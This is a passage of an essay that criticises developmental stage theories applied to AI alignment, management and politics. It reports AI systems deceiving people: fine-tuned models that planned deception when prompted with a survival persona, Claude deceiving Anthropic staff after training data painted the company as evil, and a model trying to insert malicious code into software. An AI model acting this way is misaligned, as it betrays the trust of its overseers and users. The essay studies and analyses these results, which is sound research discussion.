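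$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model now gives to an answer, $\pi_0$ is the probability it gave at the start of this phase, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The quantity $L$ falls as the Stage 6 answer becomes likelier relative to the original one. Nothing in the formula refers to stages. A developer could use it in the same way to make a model prefer polite answers to rude ones, so the developmental theory enters only through the choice of examples.

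Endo then tested the models in three ways. In the first test, two reviewers trained in Kohlberg's method scored answers to 20 new dilemmas, and they agreed closely (kappa 0.85). In the second, Endo used 40 prompts to give the model a persona with permission to deceive people in order to survive or gain power, and to request, for example, a plan to "eliminate human interference". The reviewers counted an answer as deceptive if the model complied by planning deception or manipulation, and as non-deceptive if it refused or turned the request into something ethical. The third test used 15 ordinary questions to check that the models were still useful.

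| Model | Average stage before | Average stage after | Deceptive answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, in Japanese | 4.7 | 6.0 | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o, in English | 4.9 | 6.0 | 22.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.1 | 5.6 | 87.5% |
| Llama 3 3B | 5.0 | 5.8 | 75% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 4.8 | 5.7 | 37.5% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 4.5 | 5.8 | 50% |

After training, every model scored at or near Stage 6, but the share of deceptive answers ranged from one in eight to seven in eight. In this experiment, a high stage score was almost useless for predicting how a model would respond when invited to deceive.

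GPT-4o's rate of deceptive answers fell from 62.5% to 12.5% in Japanese and from 45% to 22.5% in English. The Llama models still gave deceptive answers most of the time. The rate rose from 22.5% to 37.5% for the larger Qwen model and from 40% to 50% for the smaller one. Endo calls these three outcomes success, resistance and perverse effects.

There were only 40 prompts, so the Japanese result is the one to rely on. Endo reports a p-value below 0.00001 for it and 0.22 for the larger Qwen model. The same test gives about 0.06 for GPT-4o in English and 0.50 for the smaller Qwen model, so the Qwen models may not have become more deceptive.

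Endo judged the trained models to be at least as helpful as before on the ordinary questions. For example, when asked about removing a bloodstain, the trained GPT-4o added a warning about chlorine bleach. Endo compared the answers qualitatively and did not score them.

### Why the models may have reacted differently

Endo attributes the difference between the models mainly to how deeply the training changed each one. GPT-4o went through OpenAI's own training service, which Endo infers can adjust all of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The other models were trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. A shallow change might affect how a model talks but not what it does under pressure. On this account, Llama's new principles did not affect its behaviour, and Qwen's output cited them to justify plans it would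 have produced anyway.

That is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. The models also came from different companies and had different original training. Llama and Qwen had the same shallow training but reacted differently, and Endo tentatively attributes this to a second factor called "alignment aptitude". GPT-4o had also written the dilemmas and the Stage 6 answers, so it was learning from its own text. It improved most in the language it had written them in. Endo recommends repeating the experiment with full training for every model.

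The claim that Qwen turned ethical language to deceptive ends depends on how one reads its answers. In Endo's main example, the larger Qwen model was asked for a plan to maximise power and influence. It wrote that such a plan needs a foundation of universal ethical principles, and proposed to promote ethical AI together with humans. Endo reads this as cover for gaining influence, but counted it as a success when GPT-4o redirected a request towards cooperation and mutual respect. In an early example from the same project, a trained GPT-4o produced a plan to cooperate with people so that they would come to see it as indispensable, which also sounds like a plan for gaining influence. Reviewers could easily disagree about such answers, and Endo did not measure how often they did.

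The experiment also lacks the comparison that would matter most for stage theory. Endo could have trained another copy of GPT-4o on 50 plain refusals to deceive, or on 50 Stage 4 answers about respecting the rules. If deception had fallen as much, Stage 6 would deserve no special credit. (The paper's account of earlier work needs checking as well. Notes in the reference list describe two entries as merely "plausible", and one of them is its source for the idea that machine morality should follow human development.)

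### A landscape instead of a ladder

The Institute of Applied Metatheory's *Beyond Alignment*, a working draft, criticises Goertzel and Bugaj, and also Endo, for treating development as a ladder whose top stage is the goal. It draws on Kohlberg, Loevinger, Kegan and Commons to argue that people at different stages disagree about what a moral question is, so there is no single set of "human values" for an AI to adopt. On this view, a company that trains a model on people's preferences copies the outlook of the people it hired to provide them, and hiring more people of the same kind doesn't help.

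The last point is correct, and simple statistics explains why. Suppose that each rater's judgement is off by a shared bias $b$ plus an independent error with standard deviation $s$. The expected squared error of the average of $n$ raters is

$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

If raters share a bias of $b = 0.5$ and their independent errors have a standard deviation of $s = 1$, going from 10 raters to 1,000 reduces the expected squared error of their average rating from 0.35 to about 0.25, and adding more raters can't reduce it below 0.25. But the shared bias could come from the raters' nationality, age or schooling as easily as from their stage.

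The Institute of Applied Metatheory wants an AI that can navigate all the stages, an ability it calls meta-alignment. Such an AI would treat values as real, recognise that its own perspective is partial, compare and combine moral frameworks, look beneath surface behaviour and disclose the standards it uses. It would also identify the developmental level behind a person's claim. The institute doesn't assign AI systems themselves to stages.

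This is still a ranking, because according to the draft, later stages take in more of the moral domain than earlier ones. An AI built this way would be grading the people it advises. The draft also objects to averaging people's preferences across stages because the result matches no actual moral position, but the same is true of many good compromises, such as a speed limit that few drivers on the street would have picked exactly.

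The psychological evidence is mostly research on Kohlberg's stages, which supports the order of the first four and little beyond them. A prototype, Alethic AI, helped with the draft's literature search and editing, but the draft gives no results comparing it with other systems. The draft acknowledges that it uses integrative standards to defend an integrative theory, and that engineers would still have to work out how to build these requirements into a working system. Some of the tests it suggests are good, such as whether an AI admits when it doesn't know something, but anyone could run that test without a theory of development.

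### When the model helps write the verdict

Alis made Claude her co-author on an article that compares Claude with ChatGPT and Amodei with Altman. She asked Claude to write in its own voice about its own experience, and later brought ChatGPT into the conversation. She uses a later version of Loevinger's stages.

Replying to a reader, Alis quotes a passage in which Claude places itself around Achiever or Pluralist, the two stages before Strategist, with some abilities from later stages. Claude also writes that it never went through the losses and upheavals that move people from stage to stage, and that its apparent depth may be just "very high-fidelity pattern reproduction". Alis found ChatGPT less curious. She draws no firm conclusions but suspects that the makers' worldviews shape their products.

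Claude's doubts are reasonable, but they also count in its favour on this scale. Alis treats Amodei's frequent admissions of uncertainty as a sign of a later stage, so a model will sound more mature if it says it may not be mature. Another problem, which Claude itself noticed, is that its lack of strong attachment to an identity fits both ends of the scale. It could have outgrown the need for an identity (post-conventional) or never had a self to outgrow (pre-conventional).

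The comparison with ChatGPT wasn't equal either. Alis had switched to Claude some months earlier and given it extra instructions not to flatter her. She let Claude choose the direction of the conversation from three options, and it chose the one in which it would not be an object of study. She then asked ChatGPT the same questions, in a conversation whose theme Claude had picked. Claude also helped write the article. Alis herself says that an AI always mirrors its user to some extent. One of her readers put similar questions to Gemini, which invented a new category for itself, "Artificial Integrated Complexity".

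Her evidence about the makers has a similar weakness. The main passage from Altman comes from an update about a video product, while the passages from Amodei come from a long philosophical essay, where most people would sound more reflective.

The conversation shows that Claude can discuss itself fluently in the vocabulary of adult development, and that one experienced user preferred talking to it over ChatGPT. To compare the two models, she would need to use new accounts, ask both models the same questions many times, and have the answers rated by people who didn't know which model had written them.

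### Adolescence as a metaphor

*The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), the Amodei essay that Alis quotes, uses adolescence as a metaphor and doesn't propose a stage theory, though its title may suggest one. The adolescent is humanity, which is gaining enormous power and may lack the maturity to use it. Amodei doesn't score anyone's maturity, and his argument doesn't depend on the metaphor. The metaphor can still mislead, because most teenagers grow up if given time, but we have no comparable evidence about civilisations.

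The essay relies on experiments when it discusses how AI behaves. In one, Anthropic gave Claude training data suggesting that the company was evil. Claude then deceived Anthropic's employees, apparently because it thought it should undermine evil people.

This result complicates proposals to train AI to Stage 6. Endo chose that stage because a model with its own principles should be harder to manipulate. But if a model puts principle above authority and has false beliefs about the authority, it has a principled reason to deceive it. In its constitution for Claude, which Alis also quotes, Anthropic asks the model not to undermine human oversight of AI during the current period. A scorer might well rate such deference as Stage 4, although a model could defend it with Stage 5 reasons. A developer could sensibly want this deference even if it lowers the model's score.

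### Which parts need stages

A company deciding how soon to let a new AI system make payments on its behalf could sensibly take a developmental approach. It would train the system on simple cases before harder ones, and teach it to see a decision from the position of everyone affected, so that it can cope with situations no rule covers. It would also let the system handle small sums before large ones, so that early mistakes lose less money. Parents raise children in much this way, and it generally works better than giving a young child a set of rules and full control over spending.

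Very little of this advice depends on stages. Bugaj and Goertzel, in *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, argue for teaching by example without using a stage model. They say people shouldn't expect an AI to follow a principle unless it has seen many examples of that principle in action. They also warn that an AI that learns by imitation will pick up its teachers' hypocrisy too.

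Under a stage theory, the lessons must also come in one particular order. Endo's models averaged between 4.5 and 5.1 at first and nearly 6 after just 50 dilemmas, which looks more like learning a style than growing up. Researchers could test the claim about order by training one model on dilemmas arranged by stage and another on the same dilemmas in random order. A company can directly test whether a system sees other people's positions, for example by checking whether it identifies that a late payment will leave a small supplier unable to pay its staff.

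Extending trust in steps requires a record of conduct. Goertzel and Pitt similarly recommend that AI capable of improving itself do so slowly at first, with a lot of human involvement. If a system completes $n$ independent tasks without a serious error, the 95% upper limit on its true error rate is about $3/n$. To be 95% confident that the system makes fewer than one serious error in 1,000 payments, the company needs about 3,000 consecutive payments without one. That record is evidence only about payments like the ones in the trial, and only if the system doesn't behave better when it thinks someone is checking.

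## Using a stage label to answer criticism

Suppose a company is about to let its AI system make large payments, and an auditor objects that the trial covered only small ones. A manager who knows Spiral Dynamics replies that the auditor is at the Blue stage and needs rules to feel safe. That may well explain why the auditor objected, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the trial still covered only small payments.

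People also dismiss criticism without stage models, for example by calling a critic jealous. Stage models make this easier because each stage is supposed to include the earlier ones, so people at later stages can supposedly understand those at earlier stages but not the reverse. A supporter who thinks only people at a late stage can appreciate the theory will expect most people to object to it, and can treat every objection as a misunderstanding.

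*Frederic Laloux and His Critics* (Visser, 2018) quotes Zaid Hassan's review of a popular management book based on Wilber's colours. Hassan complains that nobody can test the claim about who understands whom, and that supporters tell objectors they are "operating from a lower level of consciousness". Visser, who runs a website for critical discussion of Wilber's work, thinks Hassan goes too far in saying the book has no scientific basis at all. But he agrees with this complaint, and says Wilber has treated his online critics the same way.

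### The "Mean Green Meme"

The best-known label of this kind is the "Mean Green Meme", Beck and Wilber's name for an unhealthy form of Green. People at Green value equality and distrust rankings. Wilber thinks some of them attack every ranking, including stage theories, partly out of narcissism they don't notice. He calls this mixture of high ideals and narcissism "boomeritis", after the baby-boom generation.

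The activist Bill Moyer, who had spent 41 years organising nonviolent movements, complained in *"The Missing Links" of Spiral Dynamics and Ken Wilber* (2002) that Wilber and the Spiral Dynamics community said a lot about unhealthy Green and hardly anything about the harm that corporations and governments do at Orange. He added that he normally works with all the levels, and said he mentioned this to avoid "being written off as a 'typical Greenie'". He was defending himself against a label that nobody had yet applied to him, although anyone could have checked his complaint by counting how often they mentioned each problem.

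Wilber replied four days later in *On the mean memes in general*, and much of his reply answers the criticism. He says that every level has a healthy and an unhealthy form, and credits healthy Green with the civil rights movement, feminism and environmental protection. He considers unhealthy Orange the most damaging of all, and points out that he had written about it at length under another name. But he also says that most attempts to separate healthy from unhealthy Green have "a strong green bias", without identifying a mistake in any of them.

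Natasha Todorovic, Cowan's business partner, tried to test the idea against data. (Cowan and Beck had by then stopped working together.) Wikipedia's *Spiral Dynamics* lists her 2002 paper, *The Mean Green Hypothesis: Fact or Fiction?*, as a refutation. But Bellamy, in *Spiral Wars* (2005), calls the paper pseudo-scientific and says it is about the wrong people, because Beck and Wilber meant a pathology that can arise from Green, while Todorovic and Cowan were discussing people who reject Green values. If he is right, her data can't rule out the pathology. They might still show that people misapply the label, if the people called Mean Green score low on Green.

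In *What We Are, That We See*, Wilber (2006) makes a broader objection, apparently to the same paper. He writes that "Cowan and friend" had tried to disprove boomeritis with Graves's data, and he thinks this can't be done because boomeritis is unconscious and tests use conscious questions.

Researchers can test for things people don't know about themselves, and Wilber gives an example. He says laboratory tests have found that the most active heterosexual campaigners against gay pornography are more aroused by it than other straight people. Whether or not that finding is sound, it depends on measuring arousal separately from campaigning. Wilber offers no separate measure of boomeritis. He says the people who complain most about the concept almost always have the worst cases, which makes complaining about it a symptom.

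Others can respond with stage labels of their own. Hampson, in *Integral Re-views Postmodernism* (2007), argues that people at Orange reject Green most strongly and people at Yellow accept it most, so talk of a Mean Green Meme is best understood as an Orange view. Wilber associates the philosopher Jacques Derrida's method of deconstruction with Green's excesses, but Hampson uses two quotations from Derrida to suggest that Derrida had reached a stage beyond Yellow. Wilber and Hampson use much the same theory to reach opposite conclusions about who is less developed, without testing anyone.

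Hampson has a better argument, which doesn't depend on anybody's stage and which Wilber could answer with evidence. Wilber says Green is stronger in Europe than in the United States, yet boomeritis seems to be mainly an American problem. If it is a disease of Green, we would expect more of it in Europe, unless something else about American culture causes it.

### Wilber's reply to his critics

Wilber posted *What We Are, That We See* on his website in June 2006, after several years of criticism online. The post is deliberately crude, and he compares himself to Wyatt Earp, the Wild West lawman whom every young gunman wants to shoot. Some of it addresses the criticism itself, such as his argument that critics were attacking positions he had revised five or ten years earlier.

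Wilber's main argument is that many of his critics' ideas are at Green or Orange, so the critics can't see the patterns he is describing, and their criticisms are "neither true nor false, but empty". He compares them to a person at Blue who tells a person at Orange that evolution is wrong because it isn't in the Bible. Evidence won't settle that dispute, and he thinks the same is true when people at Green argue with people at Turquoise.

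Wilber says that first-tier researchers will not register second-tier phenomena, so their research will be deeply flawed even if they carry it out meticulously. This protects the claim that a second tier exists from almost any negative result, because a researcher who looks for a stage beyond Green and doesn't find one can be told that she hasn't reached it herself.

Jeff Meyerhoff, one of the critics Wilber names, replied in *An "Intellectual Tragedy"*. He accepts the example about evolution, because one side relies on scripture and the other on scientific method, so they disagree about what counts as evidence. But he asks what new standard of evidence people at Turquoise have. Wilber supports his theory with arguments and research, as his critics do, and a person at Green can check whether the arguments are consistent and whether Wilber reports the research accurately.

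Meyerhoff also mentions Helena Marchand, who surveyed the research on stages beyond Piaget's last one and doubted that they exist. Marchand works in Piaget's tradition, so she probably accepts the idea of levels but finds the evidence for these later ones weak, whereas Wilber describes first-tier researchers as hostile to the idea itself.

Meyerhoff accepts psychological explanations of people's beliefs, and his book on Wilber has a chapter that explains Wilber's beliefs this way. But he says that someone's psychological reasons for holding a belief can't show whether it is true, and he recommends looking into them only after the arguments have run out.

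Meyerhoff also concedes one point. Wilber had said that his critics' positive proposals were watered-down versions of his own. Meyerhoff agrees that he had drawn too simple a contrast between his spiritual path and Wilber's intellectual one, since integral theory already allows for people who make spiritual progress without the intellectual work. Although being told that he was at Green did not persuade Meyerhoff of anything, he could check Wilber's claim about what integral theory contains, and that claim led him to concede the point.

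### Objections to AI as signs of a lower stage

Some recent writers treat objections to AI in the same way. *The Flat Earth of the Ego*, an a.i.commons essay in the voice of an AI speaking to its human collaborator, gives the name "Flat-Earthers" to people who say that AI-written work is fake or copied. It describes them as stuck at Achiever, one of Cook-Greuter's stages, where people tie their worth to their individual output, and claims that working with an AI requires the later Pluralist and Unitive stages. The AI is telling its user that he is more developed than the people who criticise him for using it, and a flattering chatbot might say this whether or not it was true.

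Kazlev's *Liberating Digital Minds* is a manifesto written mostly by Gemini 3. The AI-written part describes scenarios of AI catastrophe as "First Tier shadows cast upon a digital wall" and attributes fear of AI largely to the Red, Blue and Orange stages. In the afterword, which he wrote himself except for a paragraph by Claude, Kazlev calls the denial that AI is conscious "Orange vMEME irrationality" and equates it with the religious rejection of evolution.

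The table lists these objections with the stage that each essay assigns to them. The last column suggests what would help to answer them.

| Objection | Stage assigned to the objector | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written work is copied from human authors | Achiever | How much models reproduce, and whether the authors agreed and were paid |
| Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe | First tier, mostly Red to Orange | How AI systems behave, and how well people can control them |
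| AI is not conscious | Orange | What consciousness requires, and whether current systems have it |
| Treating AI as a spiritual being draws people away from the living Earth | Green | How people's lives change when they see AI this way |

Nothing in the last column depends on the objector's stage. Someone may worry about AI because the UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. To answer that worry, Kazlev would have to discuss the incident.

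Both essays also contain real arguments. The a.i.commons asks why a carpenter would refuse to use a power drill because he didn't invent the bit. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks all help is cheating, but not to an author who thinks a company took her work without paying, since the carpenter presumably paid for his drill. Kazlev points out that a materialist can consistently believe in conscious AI, because some philosophers think consciousness depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. But this doesn't show that doubters are irrational, because they may think today's systems don't do the right things.

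Kazlev cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as someone who has described AI as conscious. Hinton is also one of the best-known people warning that AI could escape human control. Under Kazlev's scheme, Hinton would be past Orange in his view of AI consciousness but still in the first tier in his concern about control.

### When an objection is evidence for the theory

Supporters sometimes treat criticism as confirmation, since the theory led them to expect it. Whether it confirms anything depends on how likely the criticism would have been if the theory were wrong. Let $C$ be the claim that people at earlier stages can't understand late-stage ideas, and let $E$ be the fact that critics object to a book of such ideas. Then

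$$\frac{P(C\mid E)}{P(\text{not }C\mid E)}=\frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not }C)}\times\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid\text{not }C)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a reader initially gives $C$ a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. If $C$ is true, the chance that critics will object might be 95%. But critics object to nearly every ambitious theory of human nature, so the chance might also be 95% if $C$ is false. The ratio is then 1, and the reader should still give $C$ a 20% chance. Even if the chance of objections were only 85% when $C$ is false, the reader's estimate would rise only to about 22%.

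Wilber predicts that everyone at Green will find his essay repulsive. He correctly adds that not everyone who finds it repulsive is at Green, and then invites readers to "use it as self-test". Suppose that 30 of 100 readers are at Green and all of them are repelled. The essay includes a joke about ripping out critics' eyes, so perhaps half of the other 70 are repelled too. Only 30 of the 65 repelled readers, or 46%, would then be at Green, so a reader who fails the self-test would probably be at another level.

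Wilber says that people such as Al Gore and the motivational speaker Tony Robbins have embraced his model because it works. If he counts their agreement as evidence for the model and also says it predicts his critics' disagreement, hardly any reaction could count against it. He could fairly count both if someone had measured everyone's stage separately from their opinion of the model and found that supporters scored higher.

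A blind prediction would be much better evidence. Researchers could give a stage test to a large group of people and form 20 pairs, each with one person at an earlier stage and one at a later stage, matched for vocabulary, schooling and knowledge of the subject. All 40 people would read and summarise the same passage. Before seeing any summaries, the theorist would write down the mistake they expect the earlier-stage readers to make, such as taking a ranking of values for a ranking of people's worth. Judges, including some critics of the theory, would then decide which summary in each pair comes closer to that mistake, without knowing anyone's stage.

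If stage made no difference, the theorist would be right about 10 of the 20 pairs on average. Suppose that $C$ implies a 75% success rate and that the theorist gets 15 right. The likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{0.75^{15}\times0.25^{5}}{0.5^{20}}\approx 14$$

which would raise the reader's 20% to about 77%. If the theorist got only 10 right, the same calculation would reduce it to about 1%. Critics' objections can't have either effect, because supporters expect them whatever happens.

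### When the critic really has misunderstood

People sometimes reject an argument because they lack the skill to follow it. Suppose that a disease affects one person in 1,000, and that a test detects every case but also gives a false positive for 5% of healthy people. About 50 healthy people test positive for every person who has the disease, so someone who tests positive has only about a 2% chance of having it. Many people think that person almost certainly has the disease. If they object to the 2% figure, a critic can truthfully tell them that they have ignored how rare the disease is. This is more useful than telling them that they haven't reached systemic thinking, because it identifies a step they can check for themselves.

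Some evidence also suggests that stages affect understanding. In 1969, Rest, Elliot Turiel and Kohlberg had children put moral arguments into their own words. The children found arguments one stage above their own harder to understand than those one stage below, and arguments two stages above harder still. The study measured understanding separately from agreement, and this result supports part of Wilber's claim. But the children generally preferred the arguments above their stage to those below it, which is hard to reconcile with Wilber's picture of people who become furious at ideas they don't understand.

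A sensible rule is to answer the objection first, and to attribute it to the objector's limitations only with independent evidence. The manager in the example should start by saying whether the trial covered large payments. If it did and the auditor missed this, he can show her the records. If she still objects, he can ask her to describe the company's plan in her own words. An inaccurate description is evidence that she has misunderstood the plan, but her disagreement alone is not. The manager should also try to state her objection in terms she would accept, because he may be the one who has misunderstood. Wilber endorses a demanding version of this test in the same essay, saying that people don't understand an opponent's ideas until they can argue for them better than the opponent can.

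## Whether a higher stage gives a claim to authority or greater moral worth

People draw two different conclusions from a higher stage, that the more developed person should decide for others and that this person's life and interests matter more. An argument for the first doesn't establish the second. Parents decide when a two-year-old goes to bed, but her life matters as much as theirs, and a judge can send a banker to prison without being worth more than the banker. Even if the growth-to-goodness assumption were true, neither conclusion would follow automatically.

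### Mill's exception to liberty

*On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill's well-known defence of individual freedom, argues that society may force an adult to do something only to prevent harm to others, never just for the adult's own good. Mill excluded children from this principle, and for the same reason he excluded "backward states of society", whose people he regarded as still under age.

Mill considered despotism "a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians" if the ruler aimed to improve the people and succeeded. It stopped being legitimate once the people could improve through free and equal discussion. Mill thought every nation his readers needed to consider had reached this point long ago. He evidently didn't count India, which he had helped to govern as an official of the East India Company from 1823 to 1858.

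Mill's argument compares a society to a child, but the two differ in ways that undermine it. Every parent has been a child, and people have watched countless children grow up, so they know roughly when a child can make decisions. Mill had no such record of societies growing up under despots. Parents also usually want their children to leave home one day, but a colonial governor has a reason not to declare his subjects ready to rule themselves, because he would lose his job.

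The best reply to this passage is in Mill's own second chapter. There he writes that rulers used to unlimited deference tend to feel sure of their opinions on nearly everything, and that nobody has ever become wise except by listening to critics. He points out that even the Catholic Church hears a devil's advocate before it declares someone a saint. A despot whose subjects may not contradict him has no such check, so by Mill's standards he has little reason to trust his judgement that they aren't ready.

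The exception also applied to whole peoples at once. In 1892 voters in a London constituency elected Dadabhai Naoroji, who was born in Bombay, to the House of Commons, while Indians in India still had no parliament to elect.

### Hall's "adolescent races"

Half a century later, the American psychologist G. Stanley Hall gave the comparison what he took to be a scientific basis. His two-volume *Adolescence* (1904) ends with a chapter on "adolescent races and their treatment".

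Hall relied on recapitulation, the theory that a growing individual repeats the history of its species. *A Queer History of Adolescence* traces the theory to the biologist Ernst Haeckel, who thought that embryos pass through the adult forms of their ancestors. Human embryos have gill slits, for example, which Haeckel took for the gills of an adult fish. Karl Ernst von Baer explained them better: fish embryos have the slits too, because all vertebrates look alike early on. Hall extended Haeckel's idea from bodies to minds and concluded that "savages" were children or, since they were sexually mature, "adolescents of adult size". Biologists had largely abandoned recapitulation by then. Hall admitted this but thought the theory was still useful for education and social policy.

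According to Garrison (2006), in *Ontogeny Recapitulates Savagery*, treating children and "primitives" as equivalent had dramatic implications for colonial policy. Not all of them were cruel. Hall wanted colonial powers to protect the peoples he ranked as adolescent, and he was the first president of the American Congo Reform Association, which campaigned against atrocities in King Leopold's Congo. But he thought these peoples should be cared for like children and did not grant them an adult's say in their treatment, so their protectors were left to decide what protection meant.

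*A Queer History of Adolescence* also reports that early nineteenth-century British and American newspapers called young nations adolescent to justify their independence, and even wrote of the "rights of adolescence". Later in the century, writers used the same metaphor to justify keeping states and territories dependent for longer. Since the comparison with a growing person could support either policy, something else must have determined which one writers favored.

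### Beck in South Africa

Graves also believed that individuals, cultures and the species go through the same sequence, though he didn't rank races. Don Beck applied that sequence to South Africa, and he describes the work in an interview, *Don Beck* (Beck and Volckmann, 2014). He first went there in 1981 to advise mining and steel companies, and had made 64 trips by the time of the interview. In 1991 he and the journalist Graham Linscott published *The Crucible*, a plan for the country after apartheid.

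Beck's message had an attractive side. His levels cut across race, which was an improvement in a country whose laws classified everyone by race. A favourable D Magazine column, published the same month as the book, quotes him as saying that "it's our values that count, not our genes". He told audiences that the levels differ in complexity and aren't "higher" or "lower", and that everyone has several of them. To show this, he would ask people whether they planned to steal food that night, then whether they would steal to save a starving child.

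Beck's political proposals are harder to defend. He recommends "stratified democracy", in which institutions fit the levels of the people living under them. He says that one person, one vote works when incomes reach about $5,000 a year, and that in a Purple, or tribal, system the chieftains "are the only ones who can make decisions".

Some evidence supports the income figure. Adam Przeworski and his colleagues studied political regimes from 1950 to 1990 and found that democracies collapsed more often in poor countries, and that none collapsed where income was above about $6,000 per person in 1985 dollars. But a democracy that is more likely to collapse can still be better than the alternatives. India held its first election with universal suffrage in 1951–52, when incomes were far below Beck's threshold. Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties in 1975, and the voters who removed her from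 office two years later were largely poor.

The claim about chieftains is false as a general description. In his autobiography, Nelson Mandela describes the tribal meetings he watched as a boy, where every man, whatever his rank, could speak and the regent listened until the end. Women could not take part. The claim also resembles apartheid policy. From 1951, the government gave power over Black South Africans in the reserves to chiefs it had approved, and it called the wider scheme "separate development".

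The ranking by complexity was also hard to separate from race. Beck advised Black leaders to make use of the Afrikaners and English speakers who had stayed, whom he called "one of the most complex thinking cells in the world". The apartheid state had spent several times as much on a white child's schooling as on a Black child's, so any measure that rises with schooling would have reproduced much of the old racial hierarchy.

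Beck says his trips were meant to prepare the country for its transition, and adds, "I didn't tell them that or they would kick me out." He describes working without people's knowledge on all 63 earlier trips, and says he did so because the solution had to be theirs. Hiding this from the apartheid government would be easy to justify, but other people couldn't reject or correct his plan if they didn't know it existed.

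It is also unclear how much influence Beck had. *About the Authors*, a note in one of his later books, says he served "alongside Nelson Mandela" on strategies for reconciliation. In *Back to the Future*, a chapter of that book, Viljoen attributes President F. W. de Klerk's 1990 decision to dismantle apartheid to a Yellow value system, and thinks Beck was probably the only person in the crowd outside parliament who knew what was coming. Nobody had tested de Klerk's value system, and he also faced sanctions, unrest and the end of the Cold War. Adam Kahane, who ran a well-known series of discussions about South Africa's future, doesn't mention Beck in his account of those years, according to MEMEnomics' *Invictus Don Becks Six Games to Glory* (2013). That is weak evidence that Beck had little influence, since the two may have worked with different people.

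In 2014 Beck supported Mamphela Ramphele for president of South Africa. Her party won two of the 400 seats in parliament. The election was a fair test of whether South Africans wanted her to lead, and no one had to assess the voters' developmental level to run it.

### Bateson's objection and Freinacht's reply

The history of Hall and his contemporaries became a subject of debate among supporters of stage theory in 2021, when Nora Bateson, a filmmaker and writer on systems thinking, attacked the whole theory online. The website Sloww groups her objections under headings that include violence, colonialism, industrialism and eugenics. Almost Emerging's *The Year of Terri O'Fallon*, by a writer sympathetic to stage models, credits Bateson with making people confront the theory's "genocidal resonances".

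Part of her case concerns where the theories came from. She debated a Spiral Dynamics expert on Mutations' podcast *Stages & Development* (2021), which links to an article she recommended about eugenics in Arnold Gesell's theory of child development. Gesell took his doctorate under Hall, and in 1913 he published a survey of his home town that counted the families with "feeble-minded" or insane members.

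Hanzi Freinacht answered in a post reproduced as *Hanzi Freinacht on the Validity of Stage Theories*. He claims that the evidence supports stages. He also argues that even if the idea is colonial and people therefore ought not to develop in stages, it doesn't follow that they don't. He is right, because a theory can be accurate even if people use it to do harm.

But his reply only rebuts one bad argument against the truth of stage theories. It doesn't address the claim that people who use them to rank cultures tend to do harm. If a theory is mainly used to decide who should lead, a record of harm from that use counts against using it, however accurate it is.

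Freinacht also defends the theories on ethical grounds, but his case is mixed. He says they make people less judgemental, because they explain crude opinions by a lack of conditions for growth, not by an inherent flaw. That is kinder than writing people off, though it still treats their opinions as symptoms. He says the theories help the disadvantaged by identifying who needs support, but governments can identify them by income and schooling, which are easier to measure and less insulting. He worries that without a measure of inner growth, societies will fall back on economic output, but they could also use literacy, life expectancy or surveys of life satisfaction.

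He also asks whether critics of stages are making their own hierarchy, with themselves on top for having thought more deeply. They may be, but a critic can think that one opinion is better supported than another without concluding that the person who holds it is more developed, since the same person may be wrong about the next question. Integral Life's *Navigating the Meaning Crisis* reports that Daniel Görtz, one of the two people behind the Freinacht name, went further and answered Bateson with a stage theory of attitudes to stage theories, which starts with crude acceptance or rejection and ends with an ironic belief in stages.

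Joseph Dillard, writing for Integral World, replies to this kind of defence that calling some people "ahead" serves to justify unequal treatment or giving them a larger share of resources. Freinacht, however, wants to give more resources to people who are behind. The same ranking can be used to justify either policy, just as calling a nation "adolescent" could justify its independence or its continued dependence.

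### Growth hierarchies and domination

Wilber has a different answer to the charge that ranking leads to oppression. Drawing on the writer Riane Eisler, he distinguishes hierarchies of domination, in which those above exploit those below, from hierarchies of growth, in which each level includes the one before. An organism, for example, contains its cells and would die if it oppressed them. Stages of development are supposed to form a hierarchy of growth too.

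The distinction is sound, and it answers people who think that every ranking is oppressive, since a piano course with eight grades, for example, oppresses nobody. But containment is a relation between stages within one person. Maria, who reasons at Stage 5, has kept and reorganised her own Stage 4 reasoning. She doesn't contain Paul, who is still at Stage 4, and treating him badly wouldn't harm her as damage to its cells harms an organism. The comparison with cells is therefore no safeguard for Paul once anyone uses the stages to rank Maria above him.

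Wilber adds that domination is typical of earlier stages and that people outgrow it. The modest correlations between moral reasoning and conduct give this claim about behaviour only slight support. Integral Life's *The Beams and Struts of Consciousness* says that people regularly return to earlier stages under stress. If so, a leader chosen for a late stage may revert to an earlier one during a war or a bank run, when the public would most want the later one.

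### Why knowing better doesn't make someone the boss

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund divides the case for rule by the wise into three claims:

1. Political decisions can be better or worse by a standard that doesn't depend on what people vote for.
2. Some people know better than others which decisions are better.
3. Those people should therefore have authority over the rest.

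Estlund accepts the first two claims and rejects the third. He suggests replying "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" to anyone who infers the third from the second, an inference he calls the expert/boss fallacy.

His reason is that power over other people needs a justification that all the reasonable people among them could accept. Reasonable people may agree that some of them are wiser than others, but they won't agree on who. Kohlberg and Gilligan, for example, reasonably disagreed about moral maturity. Kohlberg would have put a consistent defender of universal justice at the top of his scale, while Gilligan thought the scale undervalued people who excel at care.

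Estlund allows that someone can have authority over people who haven't consented to it. After a plane crash, for example, a flight attendant may order an uninjured passenger to help the wounded. The passenger has a duty to obey even if he refuses to recognise the attendant's authority, because it would be wrong to refuse. That authority comes from an emergency and a role that anyone can recognise. It lasts an hour or so and doesn't depend on the attendant being more developed than everyone else on the plane.

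Estlund's second objection concerns how the wise are selected. Mill proposed in 1861 that educated people should get extra votes. Estlund allows that education may improve people's political judgement, but the educated could also share biases whose harm outweighs that benefit.

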